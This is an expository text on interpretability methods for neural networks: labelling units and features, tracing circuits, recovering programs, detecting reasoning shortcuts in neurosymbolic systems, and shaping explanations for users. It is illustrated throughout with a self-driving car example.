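When the car braked at the shop sign, a formal explanation could at best have shown the engineer which pixels guaranteed the report of a red light, but not what the extractor computed from them. Marra and colleagues suggest explaining this step with methods for studying the network's own computation.

Many of these methods examine one unit at a time. A unit, or neuron, is an element of a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. Each filter in an image network is also a unit, but it produces one activation for each position in the image.

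### Scoring the overlap with a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced a way to name such units automatically. They collected images annotated with about 1,200 concepts, such as "lamp" and "blue", most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, their program finds the cut-off that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceed and treats those positions as active. It then compares the active positions *A* with the positions *C* of each concept, using a score called intersection over union:

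$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Suppose a unit is active at 200 positions and "water" covers 300, with 150 positions in common. Together they cover 200 + 300 − 150 = 350 positions, so the score is 150/350, or about 0.43, where 1 is a perfect match.

The unit takes the name of its highest-scoring concept if the score is above 0.04, a low threshold. In the example, 20 shared positions would be enough, although 90% of the unit's activity would then lie outside the water. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes *Network Dissection* on the grounds that only a small fraction of units pass even this threshold in the network with the best results, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. But the method itself keeps some scores low. If sky covers a tenth of all positions, a unit that responds only to sky can't score above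 0.05, because it counts as active at only 0.5% of positions.

Bau and colleagues also asked people whether the names fitted. For the units people could interpret in the last filtering layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names, partly because the annotations had few words for simple patterns.

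Another experiment tested whether single units match concepts better than mixtures of units do. The researchers replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures that kept all the information. The rest of the network could undo the mixing and make exactly the same decisions, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. So training tends to line up single units with concepts, but a network can work equally well without this.

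### Names that combine several concepts

The unit in the example may respond to rivers and ponds but hardly ever to blue water. "Water and not blue" covers 180 positions, and the unit is active at 140 of them, so the name's score is 140/240, or 0.58. The new name excludes 120 positions with blue water, and the unit is active at only ten of those.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, search for such formulas automatically. Their program scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these with another concept, using "and", "or" or "not", and again keeps the ten best. In a network that recognises scenes, the single-concept label for one unit was "bullring", which scored 0.05. A formula with ten concepts scored 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields in general, except football fields.

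The average score of the network's 512 units rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas with up to ten. A rise of this kind doesn't prove that the formulas describe the units better. A search that may use longer formulas still has the short ones available, so its best score shouldn't fall. It also has far more chances of a lucky match. By the counting rule in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025), 1,105 concepts and three connectives allow about 12 billion formulas with three concepts. Suppose "igloo" covers five positions, all in one photograph, and the unit happens to be active at four of them. "Water and not blue, or igloo" then scores 0.60 instead of 0.58. A fair comparison would score the finished formulas on images that the search hadn't used. (Keeping only ten formulas at each step can also miss the best one, as *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional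 Explanations for Neurons* points out.)

Mu and Andreas therefore looked at the formulas for 128 units themselves. They judged that 69% of the units had learned a meaningful combination and that the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Some combinations made sense only to someone looking at the images. For example, the unit labeled "cradle or bus or fire escape" detected vertical rails, which the annotations had no word for.

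Later work addressed two other limits. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that these names describe only a unit's highest activations. They instead sort the activations into ranges and look for a formula for each range. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses another model to mark the concepts in the images, so users can add words that no human annotator had provided. That model's mistakes can then also affect the names.

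### Searching a hierarchy for a description

Concept induction takes inputs that activate a unit strongly, inputs that barely activate it, and a hierarchy of classes, and searches for a description that fits the first group but not the second. For images, it requires a list of the objects in each image but not their locations. The hierarchy can supply general terms, so images of buses, vans and taxis might get the description "vehicle" even if no annotator used that word.

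In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) applied this to ResNet50V2, an image network they had trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. They studied the 64 neurons of a layer near the output and used a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. For each neuron, the positive examples were images that produced at least 80% of its highest activation, and the negative examples were images that produced at most 20%.

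The program ranks descriptions by coverage, the share of examples they sort correctly. With 20 positive and 80 negative images, a description that fits 18 positive and 4 negative images has a coverage of (18 + 76)/100 = 0.94. Coverage can be misleading when most examples are negative, because a description that fits none of these images would still score 0.80.

The researchers therefore tested each label on new pictures found by searching Google Images for it. They confirmed the label if at least 80% of these pictures activated the neuron. Of the crosswalk pictures, 89% activated the neuron labelled "crosswalk", compared with 29% of the pictures found with other labels. The neuron labelled "fire hydrant" had a coverage of 0.99, but only 6% of the fire hydrant pictures activated it.

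Dalal and colleagues then ran a statistical test on images held back from this step to check whether the confirmed neurons responded more strongly to their own label than to others. They also compared concept induction with two other sources of labels, CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4. CLIP-Dissect uses a vision-language model to choose from 20,000 common English words, and GPT-4 was given lists of the objects in the positive and negative images.

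| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Neurons that also passed the statistical test | Different labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 14 |

(The last column counts the labels in the paper's result tables. Its text gives 19, 5 and 12.)

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best, because it produced the most varied labels. GPT-4 labelled more neurons successfully, but mostly with whole scenes such as "bathroom" and "kitchen", which were among the categories the network had learned to output. Labelling a neuron "kitchen" does little to explain how the network recognises kitchens. For one neuron that GPT-4 labelled "kitchen", concept induction gave "teapot and saucepan", which suggests that the network may recognise kitchens by detecting objects like these.

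The confirmation step was easier to pass than it looks. The paper's tables define activation as at least 80% of the neuron's maximum, but *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) gives several of the same percentages for any activation above zero. By that standard, 49% of unrelated pictures activated the neuron labelled "edifice and skyscraper", and with a cut-off of 20%, 22% did. The statistical test is better evidence than the confirmation rates because it compares how strong the activations are.

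In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the procedure with another network and image collection. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 passed the statistical test. Six of these neurons had the same label, "snowy mountain", which was also one of the ten scenes the network had to recognise. Another that passed was labelled "broccoli and cheese", although food was not one of the scenes. This neuron may respond to something that pictures of food share with pictures of kitchens or dining rooms.

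Success rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same standard for confirming a label. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), which applies the method to music, requires only half of the matching recordings to activate the neuron, but it also requires a stronger activation.

Looking at single neurons can miss a concept that is spread over many of them. Dalal and colleagues also trained small classifiers to detect each concept from all 64 activations together. The classifier for fire hydrants was right on about 93% of its test pictures, although the neuron with that label hardly responded to fire hydrants.

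### Sparse features and circuits in language models

The spreading of concepts across units is a particular problem in language models, which have to represent far more concepts than they have units. Sawant and Krejčí describe how these models use superposition, in which each concept is a pattern across many units and each unit belongs to many patterns.

Two units are enough to represent three concepts in this way:

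| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer reads off the first concept by multiplying the two activations by 1 and 0 and adding the products. If only the first concept is present, the result is 1. If only the second or third is present, the result is −0.5, which the layer can treat as absent. If the first and second occur together, their activations add up to 0.5 in unit 1 and 0.87 in unit 2, and the result for each concept is only 0.5. The scheme therefore works well as long as concepts rarely occur together. But someone who studies unit 1 alone will find that it reacts to all three concepts.

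A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a second network, trained to describe the activations *a* of the first with a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where *f<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of feature *i*, which can't be negative, and *â* is the attempt to rebuild the activations from the features. The first term punishes a bad reconstruction, and the second pushes most features to zero. People, or another language model, then look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a name. These names need the same tests as the names of single units.

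A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it learns to compute a layer's output from its input, so it can take the layer's place. Researchers build a replacement model by substituting transcoders for the layers that are hard to read, and can then follow the connections from one feature to the next. In Sawant and Krejčí's example, a text mentions Michael Jordan. One feature responds to the name and another to sport, and together they activate a later feature for discussion of basketball.

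A circuit is a group of parts that jointly carries out a task like this. One well-studied kind uses induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Aunt Sally" has appeared and the word "Aunt" comes up again, one part of the circuit finds the word that followed "Aunt" the first time, and another copies "Sally" forward as the likely next word.

A replacement model is also a surrogate, so a trace through its features may not describe how the original model works. Researchers therefore have to compare the two models' outputs and test the important steps on the original.

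### Recovering a whole program

Researchers have tried to recover the complete computation of very small networks. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that turns a trained network into a Python program. MIPS works on recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next.

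MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then rewrites its weights in a simpler but equivalent form. Next, it checks whether the hidden states fall into a regular pattern. Suppose a hidden state takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Each value is 1.5 times a whole number, plus 0.2, so the network is probably storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS can then write the network's behaviour as a table of whole numbers and search for a short formula that produces the table.

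In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters that encoded two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. The network had therefore learned the addition method taught in school. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the resulting program correctly adds binary numbers of any length, which no set of test cases could show.

The rewriting step makes the programs easier to read. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without this step produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483, which would not help a reader. With the step, the program gave the same answers by storing the five numbers and adding them.

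The networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, and MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of them. It failed, for example, when a network stored information as continuous quantities rather than whole numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only example inputs and outputs, solved 30 tasks, but MIPS solved 13 that it did not. Later language models would probably solve more, but a program that a language model writes from examples shows only one way to do the task, which may not be how the network does it.

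*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extends the idea to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It translates a network into a program that behaves identically, given a simplifying assumption about one type of layer, then removes unneeded parts. The resulting program is often short and readable, but the experiments used small networks that solved formal problems, and nobody has recovered a readable program for a whole commercial language model.

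### Testing whether the network uses the concept

Even if the engineer finds a unit in the car's extractor whose activity matches red lights almost perfectly, the rest of the network may not use it. Sawant and Krejčí make the same point about classifiers trained on a network's activations, like the one for fire hydrants. Such a classifier shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it to produce its output.

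Counting labels doesn't reveal what a network relies on either. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, studied networks that can often classify crop photographs from small patches showing mostly background. They tested 48,013 possible labels, each pairing a neuron with a visual property such as a texture, and confirmed 27.4%. Stronger reliance on the background did not consistently come with a higher confirmation rate. The rate was lowest, at 19.2%, for cassava images, where that reliance was strong, and highest, at 40.5%, for sugarcane images, where it was moderate.

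To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change something, most simply the input, and observe the output. In Mu and Andreas's scene network, the unit for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the answer "swimming hole". When they coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, the network answered "grotto" instead. They also studied a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. One of its units responded to the word "nobody" and made the answer "contradiction" more likely. The network had correctly answered that "The ladies are cooking" follows from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly answered "contradiction".

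These tests show that people can use the labels to predict a network's mistakes, which is useful for debugging. They are weaker evidence about the units, because a change to the input affects many units at once. The blue water also misled several other networks that did not contain the same unit. Mu and Andreas see this as a sign of a bias in the shared training data and warn against taking a label as causal proof that a network encodes a concept.

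A more direct test is to change the unit instead of the input. The engineer could set the unit to zero while the extractor processes the image with the shop sign. If the probability of a red light falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the extractor was relying on that unit. But the unit may never be zero on images of real streets, so the unusual value alone could make the network fail. A safer method, called activation patching, is to replace the unit's activation with its activation from the previous day's image of the same junction, when the sign was off.

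If the probability stays at 0.9, the result is harder to interpret because the extractor may not use the unit, or other units may carry the same information. The engineer would then have to change several units together, or a sparse feature that combines them.

In 2025, a team at Anthropic applied such tests to a large language model too, tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku and checking them by strengthening or suppressing features. When the model wrote rhyming verse, features for a possible rhyme became active before it began the line. Suppressing them made the line end in a different word, so the model was using those features to plan the rhyme. The team also concluded that faithfully describing the model's mechanisms would apparently require an overwhelmingly large graph of causes. An engineer with a specific question, such as whether the sign triggered the unit for red lights, needs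 only a small part of such a graph.

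## Checking that the symbols mean what their names say

The engineer examined the extractor because the car had stopped at a green light. But if an extractor misnames what it detects and the decisions are still always right, nobody has a reason to check it. This is called a reasoning shortcut, and it is the main threat to explanations by derivation, because the stated reason is false even though every step from the concepts to the decision is valid.

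### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

Suppose developers train the car only on images labelled "stop" or "go". The extractor might learn to report "red light" whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never report "pedestrian". Either concept is enough to stop the car, so every decision is right. But when the car stops for a woman crossing a road without traffic lights, its display reads "stopped: red light detected".

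*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* points out that this can happen even if the rule and the labels are correct and the images cover every combination of lights and pedestrians. The faulty extractor leads to the same decisions as a correct one on all of these images, so training doesn't favour the correct one.

The error shows up when the rules change. Suppose the developers put the same extractor into an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. When someone is on the road, the extractor reports a red light and no pedestrian, and the ambulance drives on. A formal proof that the vehicle always stops when the extractor reports a pedestrian would not have helped, because it would not have covered whether the extractor's reports are correct.

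As long as the rules and the kinds of scene stay the same, a shortcut does not make the decisions less accurate. A team can therefore accept a shortcut if it needs only correct decisions, but not if it wants to explain them or reuse the extractor.

### Counting the mappings that fit

The same problem arises with handwritten digits. Suppose a network reads one digit at a time and has only two training examples, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 mappings fit the examples, and 59 of them are shortcuts.

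In general, a mapping α turns the true concepts *g* of an example into the concepts that the network reports, and the rules β turn concepts into a decision. The number of shortcuts is

$$\#\{\alpha : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\} - 1$$

where the 1 stands for the intended mapping. Three of the car's four combinations of red light and pedestrian lead to "stop". An extractor that sees the whole image could report any of these three in place of any other, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings and 26 shortcuts. If ten combinations led to the same decision, there would be ten billion mappings.

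Some rules leave an ambiguity that no amount of data can remove. The rule XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same, so a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all the labels right. With addition, the sum 0 can come only from two 0s and the sum 2 only from two 1s, so the network has to read both bits correctly. Addition with all ten digits has no such shortcut either, because each digit gives a different sum when added to itself, provided that the same network reads each digit separately. A network that took both images as input at once could swap the two digits and still get every sum right.

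### When correct labels are enough

In 2024, Yang and colleagues proved that an extractor can have no error on the decisions and unlimited error on the concepts. The proof assumes that some decision in the training data fits more than one combination of concepts, and that the extractor can learn any mapping. The concept error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true concepts, so it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. It is 4.6 for a probability of 1% and 13.8 for one in a million. The proof shows that such an extractor exists, but not that training will find it.

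Wang, Tsamoura and Roth had published a more encouraging result in 2023. It applies when one network reads each item separately and the rule gives a different label to each row of identical items, as addition does for two 0s, two 1s and so on. The error on concepts then has an upper limit that shrinks with the error on labels, roughly as

$$\text{concept error} \lesssim (\text{label error})^{1/k}$$

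where *k* is the number of items. To see why, suppose a network misreads a share *p* of all 7s as 1s. It will misread both digits in a share *p*² of the pairs of 7s, and all of those sums will be wrong. For two digits, a label error of 1% is therefore still compatible with a concept error of around 10%, or more if pairs of 7s are rare. The number of training examples needed also rises steeply with *k*.

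For other systems, labels are enough if the count of shortcuts is zero and three conditions hold. The image must determine which concepts are present, the concepts must determine the decision, and the logic must not reward the network for splitting its prediction between combinations of concepts that lead to different decisions. Probabilistic logic meets the last condition, but fuzzy logic meets it only with suitable operators. The guarantee covers only combinations that occurred in training.

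### Asking a solver before training

A team can look for shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give the rules to a solver, exclude the intended mapping from the network's outputs to names, and search for another that satisfies the rules. Their theory covers one-to-one mappings, in which no two outputs share a name.

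A simpler test is to exchange two names and see whether a rule breaks. Takemura and colleagues prove that in a task without shortcuts, every such exchange must break a rule, but that a task can meet this condition and still have shortcuts. Their counterexample has three outputs named 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Exchanging any two names breaks a rule, but moving all three along by one, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0, does not. Neither does moving them along by two, so a team that tried only exchanges would miss both shortcuts.

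Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and counting shortcuts is #P-complete, so in the worst case the full search can take exponential time with any known method. If it finds shortcuts, people can rule them out by saying what some of the outputs should mean. With *k* shortcuts and *r* names, they need at least log<sub>*r*</sub>(*k* + 1) answers, and at most one for each disputed output. For example, suppose four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3, the first and fourth must add up to 3, and so must the second and third. Eight one-to-one mappings fit, seven of them shortcuts, so at least two answers are needed. Two are also enough: if the first output means 0, for instance, only two mappings remain, and asking about the second output decides between them.

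Takemura and colleagues tried the search on eight tasks from rsbench, a set of benchmarks that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024 to study reasoning shortcuts. BDD-OIA, the most realistic of them, consists of dashcam images with the actions open to the driver. The last column gives the number of outputs whose meaning a simple repair program had to fix before no shortcut was left:

| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts | One-to-one shortcuts | Outputs fixed |
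|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR (bits) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half (sums of 0 to 4) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd (sums) | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math (equations) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR (scenes of solids) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| Kandinsky (patterns of shapes) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
| SDD-OIA (simulated driving) | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

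The search took about half a second at most. The large counts should be read with caution because the search stopped at 10,000 mappings and used only two to eight artificial examples for the four tasks without handwritten digits. More examples can only rule out mappings, so the full BDD-OIA data may leave far fewer.

On the harder repair tasks, BDD-OIA and Kandinsky, the program had to fix the meaning of every output, so the rules and examples saved no work. The two failures are odd, because fixing every output leaves only the intended mapping by definition. Choosing outputs at random did repair CLE4EVR in 80% of runs, with about seven outputs fixed.

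### What trained systems learned

MNIST-Half shows how little the labels can reveal. Its four training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. They settle the meaning of 0 and 1 but allow three mappings for the other digits. The last column gives the share of the standard test images of 0 to 4 that each mapping would get right:

| 2, 3 and 4 read as | Training sums correct | Digits correct |
|---|---|---|
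| 2, 3 and 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3, 2 and 3 | 100% | 41% |
| 4, 1 and 2 | 100% | 41% |

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, trained several systems on this task. Their own method writes the rules as a matrix in which each column stands for one specific statement or its negation, such as "the first image is a 2 and the second is a 3". If a rule fails, the correction goes straight to the statements involved. They then added more sums and measured how many digits each system read correctly:

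| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| NeurASP, every digit pair written out | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| NeurASP, compact rules | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With four sums, the matrix method and NeurASP, which combines a network with a solver for answer set programming, both scored as expected for a network that had taken a shortcut. Adding the sum 0 + 2 leaves only the intended mapping, because once 2 is fixed, the other sums fix 3 and 4. The remaining errors in the middle column must therefore come from training rather than ambiguity. So the extra sums removed the shortcuts. The matrix method only helped the network learn from those sums, and it did so more slowly than one version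 of NeurASP.

The lowest scores probably have a cause other than shortcuts. A network that gave the same answer for every image would score about 19%, but it would not have learned a shortcut, because it would get most of the sums wrong. DeepProbLog's 0.2% is hard to believe, because the sums in the last column determine every digit and the same paper reports that DeepProbLog did well on a similar task. A fault in the set-up seems more likely than a weakness of the method.

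A network can also satisfy a rule by never meeting the rule's condition. In another test, Takemura and Inoue gave no labels for the digit 6, only the rule that if an image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6. With semantic loss, the network never classified an upside-down 6 as a 9, so it never broke the rule, and it recognised none of the 6s. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of them, and DeepStochLog, a system based on probabilistic grammars, recognised 97.7%. On a second collection of handwritten digits, these figures fell to 42.4% and 56.6%.

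### Finding a shortcut in a finished system

The most reliable check is to have people label the concepts in some test images and compare their labels with the extractor's output. For the car, a table of true against extracted concepts would show that the extractor labels images with a pedestrian and no red light as "red light". The test set needs many images with a pedestrian and no red light, because the label "red light" would look correct in a scene that contains both.

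Concept collapse is the share of possible concept values that the extractor never outputs. If it reads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, it never outputs 4, so one of the five possible values is missing and the collapse is 0.2. A network that swaps 0 and 1 still outputs both values, so its collapse is 0 even though it misreads every bit.

A team without concept labels can train several extractors from different starting points and compare the concepts they identify in the same images. If all of them lead to the right decisions but identify different concepts, at least some have learned a shortcut. Agreement is less conclusive, because all of them may have learned the same shortcut.

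Another test, based on the ambulance case, needs labels only for decisions. The team can leave the extractor unchanged, replace the rule with one that treats red lights and pedestrians differently, and check whether the decisions are still right.

### What the remedies cost

The two sums with 60 possible mappings make it easy to compare remedies. Each row of this table adds a requirement to those sums:

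| Additional requirement | Mappings that still fit |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Different digits must get different readings | 36 |
| Also predict whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Concept label for the 4 | 6 |
| Also predict the product | 4 |
| Concept labels for the 4 and the 3 | 1 |
| More examples: 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. Two labels are enough here because the network processes each digit separately. An extractor that processes whole street scenes could memorize the labelled combinations and use a shortcut for the rest, so in the worst case people would have to label every combination. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* lists concept labels as preventing all shortcuts in tests with digits, Kandinsky patterns and scenes of solids, but not on BDD-OIA.

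Training on several tasks at once helps if the tasks distinguish different concepts, but it requires extra labels for each task. Combining sums and products still leaves unintended mappings in these two examples, although *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* presents the combination as leaving only the intended one. A network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets 9 and 20, and one that swaps 2 and 3 still gets 5 and 6. Adding the question of which digit is larger would rule out these swaps.

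Changing the rules requires no labels, but developers must know what to change. They could add the rule that a light is never red and green at once. If the extractor recognises green lights correctly, it can no longer mistake a pedestrian at a green light for a red light. It could still mistake a red light for a pedestrian, but that error is safer because the ambulance would stop when it didn't have to. This remedy doesn't work for addition, because nobody can change the rules of arithmetic to suit a network.

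Reconstruction adds a second network that must redraw the image from the reported concepts. If the extractor reads both 2 and 5 as "4", the second network lacks the information to draw the right digit, so training discourages mappings that merge concepts. This requires no labels either, but it leaves every mapping that only swaps names, so 36 of the 60 remain. Reconstruction has prevented shortcuts in some digit tasks, but Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) say in *Right for the Right Reasons* that it fails in harder ones, such as those in rsbench. They say entropy maximisation, which encourages the network to use all combinations of concepts about equally often, fails there too.

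Their own remedy uses prototypes. The extractor turns each image into a point in a space with many dimensions, and the prototype of a concept is the average of the points for a few labelled examples. The closer a new image lies to a prototype, the more probable the concept:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-d_c^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-d_{c'}^2}}$$

where *d<sub>c</sub>* is the distance from image *x* to the prototype of concept *c*. If the squared distance is 1 to the prototype for "2" and 3 to the one for "3", and there are no others, the probability of "2" is 0.88. When a decision is wrong, training moves the image mainly towards or away from nearby prototypes, so what it looks like affects how the network corrects itself. An ordinary network can fit the few labelled images and ignore them everywhere else.

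With one labelled example for each concept, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's average F1 score for concepts from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on a Kandinsky task. The gain depends on images of the same concept lying close together, which is plausible for digits but less so for a concept like "obstacle", which covers cones, dogs and fallen branches. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report significant improvements on BDD-OIA. But *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* lists four remedies tested on that data, including prototypes, and none of them prevented all shortcuts.

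### Extractors that signal their doubts

If a team can't remove a shortcut, it can try to make the system show which concepts are in doubt. BEARS, a method that Marconato and colleagues published in 2024, trains an ensemble of extractors to predict different concepts from one another while still leading to the right decisions. The system then averages their predictions.

Suppose one extractor reports "red light" for both red lights and pedestrians, and another reports "pedestrian" for both. For an image with only a red light, averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 0.5. The car can then display "stopped: red light or pedestrian, unclear which", which is less informative than a single reason but true. The team can also see which concepts most need labels. Concepts that the rules and examples determine should keep their high probabilities, because extractors that disagreed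 about them would get decisions wrong.

A single extractor that treats its concepts as independent can't express this kind of doubt. The ensemble is certain that exactly one of the two concepts is present:

| Red light | Pedestrian | Ensemble | Independent concepts at 0.5 each | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.5 | 0.25 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.5 | 0.25 | stop |
| yes | yes | 0 | 0.25 | stop |
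| no | no | 0 | 0.25 | go |

The ensemble gives "stop" a probability of 1, while the independent extractor gives it only 0.75. Training penalises the missing 0.25, and the extractor can avoid the penalty only by becoming certain of at least one concept, whether or not it is the right one. The independence assumption therefore pushes the network towards false confidence. In 2025, van Krieken and colleagues showed that the assumption keeps models from representing uncertainty over combinations of concepts.

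An ensemble avoids the problem only if the system applies the rule to each extractor's output before averaging the decisions. If it averages the concept probabilities before multiplying them, the probability of "stop" returns to 0.75. Ensembles also take several times as much computation to train. A later method, NeSyDM, instead uses a diffusion model, which builds its answer in several steps so that the value of one concept can depend on another.

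### When the system learns its rules too

The rules so far were fixed, which excluded many mappings. A system that also learns its rules can adapt them to wrong names. When the rules of arithmetic are given, full digit addition has no shortcut if one network reads each digit. If the system must also learn the addition table, it can rename the ten digits in any of 3,628,800 ways, learn a matching table and still get every sum right.

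Someone who read "3 and 7 make 2" in such a table would notice something was wrong. But if the car's extractor swaps red lights and pedestrians, the learned rule is still "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", which looks correct. So reading the rules is not enough to check the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues studied these joint shortcuts in concept bottleneck models in 2025. They proved that, under conditions like those for fixed rules, a system has no joint shortcuts at all if it has none with definite, yes-or-no mappings.

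Concept labels matter even more in this case because they tie the names to the images. In a label-free bottleneck model, if the vision-language model confuses two concepts, the learned rules will adapt to the confusion.

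## Fitting an explanation to its user and testing whether it helps

A derivation can be of little use to the person who asks for it, even when every concept in it is accurately named. It may be too long, use words she doesn't know or answer a question she didn't ask. Developers can fix much of this by editing the derivation before displaying it, but they need an experiment to find out whether the edited version helps.

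### From a derivation to an answer

Suppose the car now has finer concepts and rules. It stops if a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist, is within two metres of its lane. It slows down if the person is between two and five metres away, and otherwise drives on. One morning it stops, and the log contains this derivation:

1. The object on the left is a child on a scooter.
2. A child on a scooter is a scooter rider, and a scooter rider is a vulnerable road user.
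3. The object is 1.6 metres from the lane.
4. A vulnerable road user is within two metres of the lane, so the car stops.

The program should first keep only the steps that bear on the contrast in the question. If the passenger asks why the car stopped rather than driving on, the answer has to mention the child, because without her the car would have driven on. If the passenger asks why it stopped rather than slowing down, the child's presence makes no difference, since the car would slow down for her too. Only the distance separates the two outcomes, so the answer is "because she was less than two metres from the lane". To find it, the program tries to derive "slow down" from the same facts and notes which condition fails. (A solver can compute similar contrasts for models that have no readable derivation.)

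Next, the program can replace details with broader concepts from an ontology, a hierarchy in which "is a" links connect each concept to more general ones. It could move from "child on a scooter" to "scooter rider", "vulnerable road user" and "road user". It should stop at the concept the rule uses, "vulnerable road user". A lorry is also a road user, so a passenger who reads "stopped for a road user near the lane" might expect the car to stop for every parked lorry. Few passengers know the term "vulnerable road user", so the display could say "a person near the lane".

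Broader concepts are also more certain. Suppose the extractor gives "child on a scooter" a probability of 0.55, "adult on a scooter" 0.35 and "dustbin" 0.10. The object can be only one of these, so "person on a scooter" has a probability of 0.90. A display that said "child" would be wrong in almost half of such cases.

A passenger may also use a word that the ontology lacks. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes a proposal by Kambhampati and colleagues for a vocabulary that starts with the task's concepts and grows through user feedback. Each new word then needs its own grounding, which is difficult.

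The answer should also state how certain it is and where it applies. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) includes both among its criteria for a good explanation, and calls an explanation translucent if it is open about its limits. "Probably a person on a scooter" is enough for the passenger. A figure such as 90% is accurate only if about nine in ten reports given that figure turn out to be right, which the developers have to check. "Distances are less reliable in heavy rain" is more informative to the passenger than a general warning that the system can make mistakes.

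Finally, the system should take follow-up questions, because nobody can anticipate everything she will want to know. If she asks how the car detected a person, the program can report the extractor's probabilities, where the derivation ends. If she asks what would have happened at three metres, it can change that fact and rerun the rules. It can answer "why two metres?" only if someone has stored the reason. Such systems are still unusual. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 user studies, that most explanations remain static.

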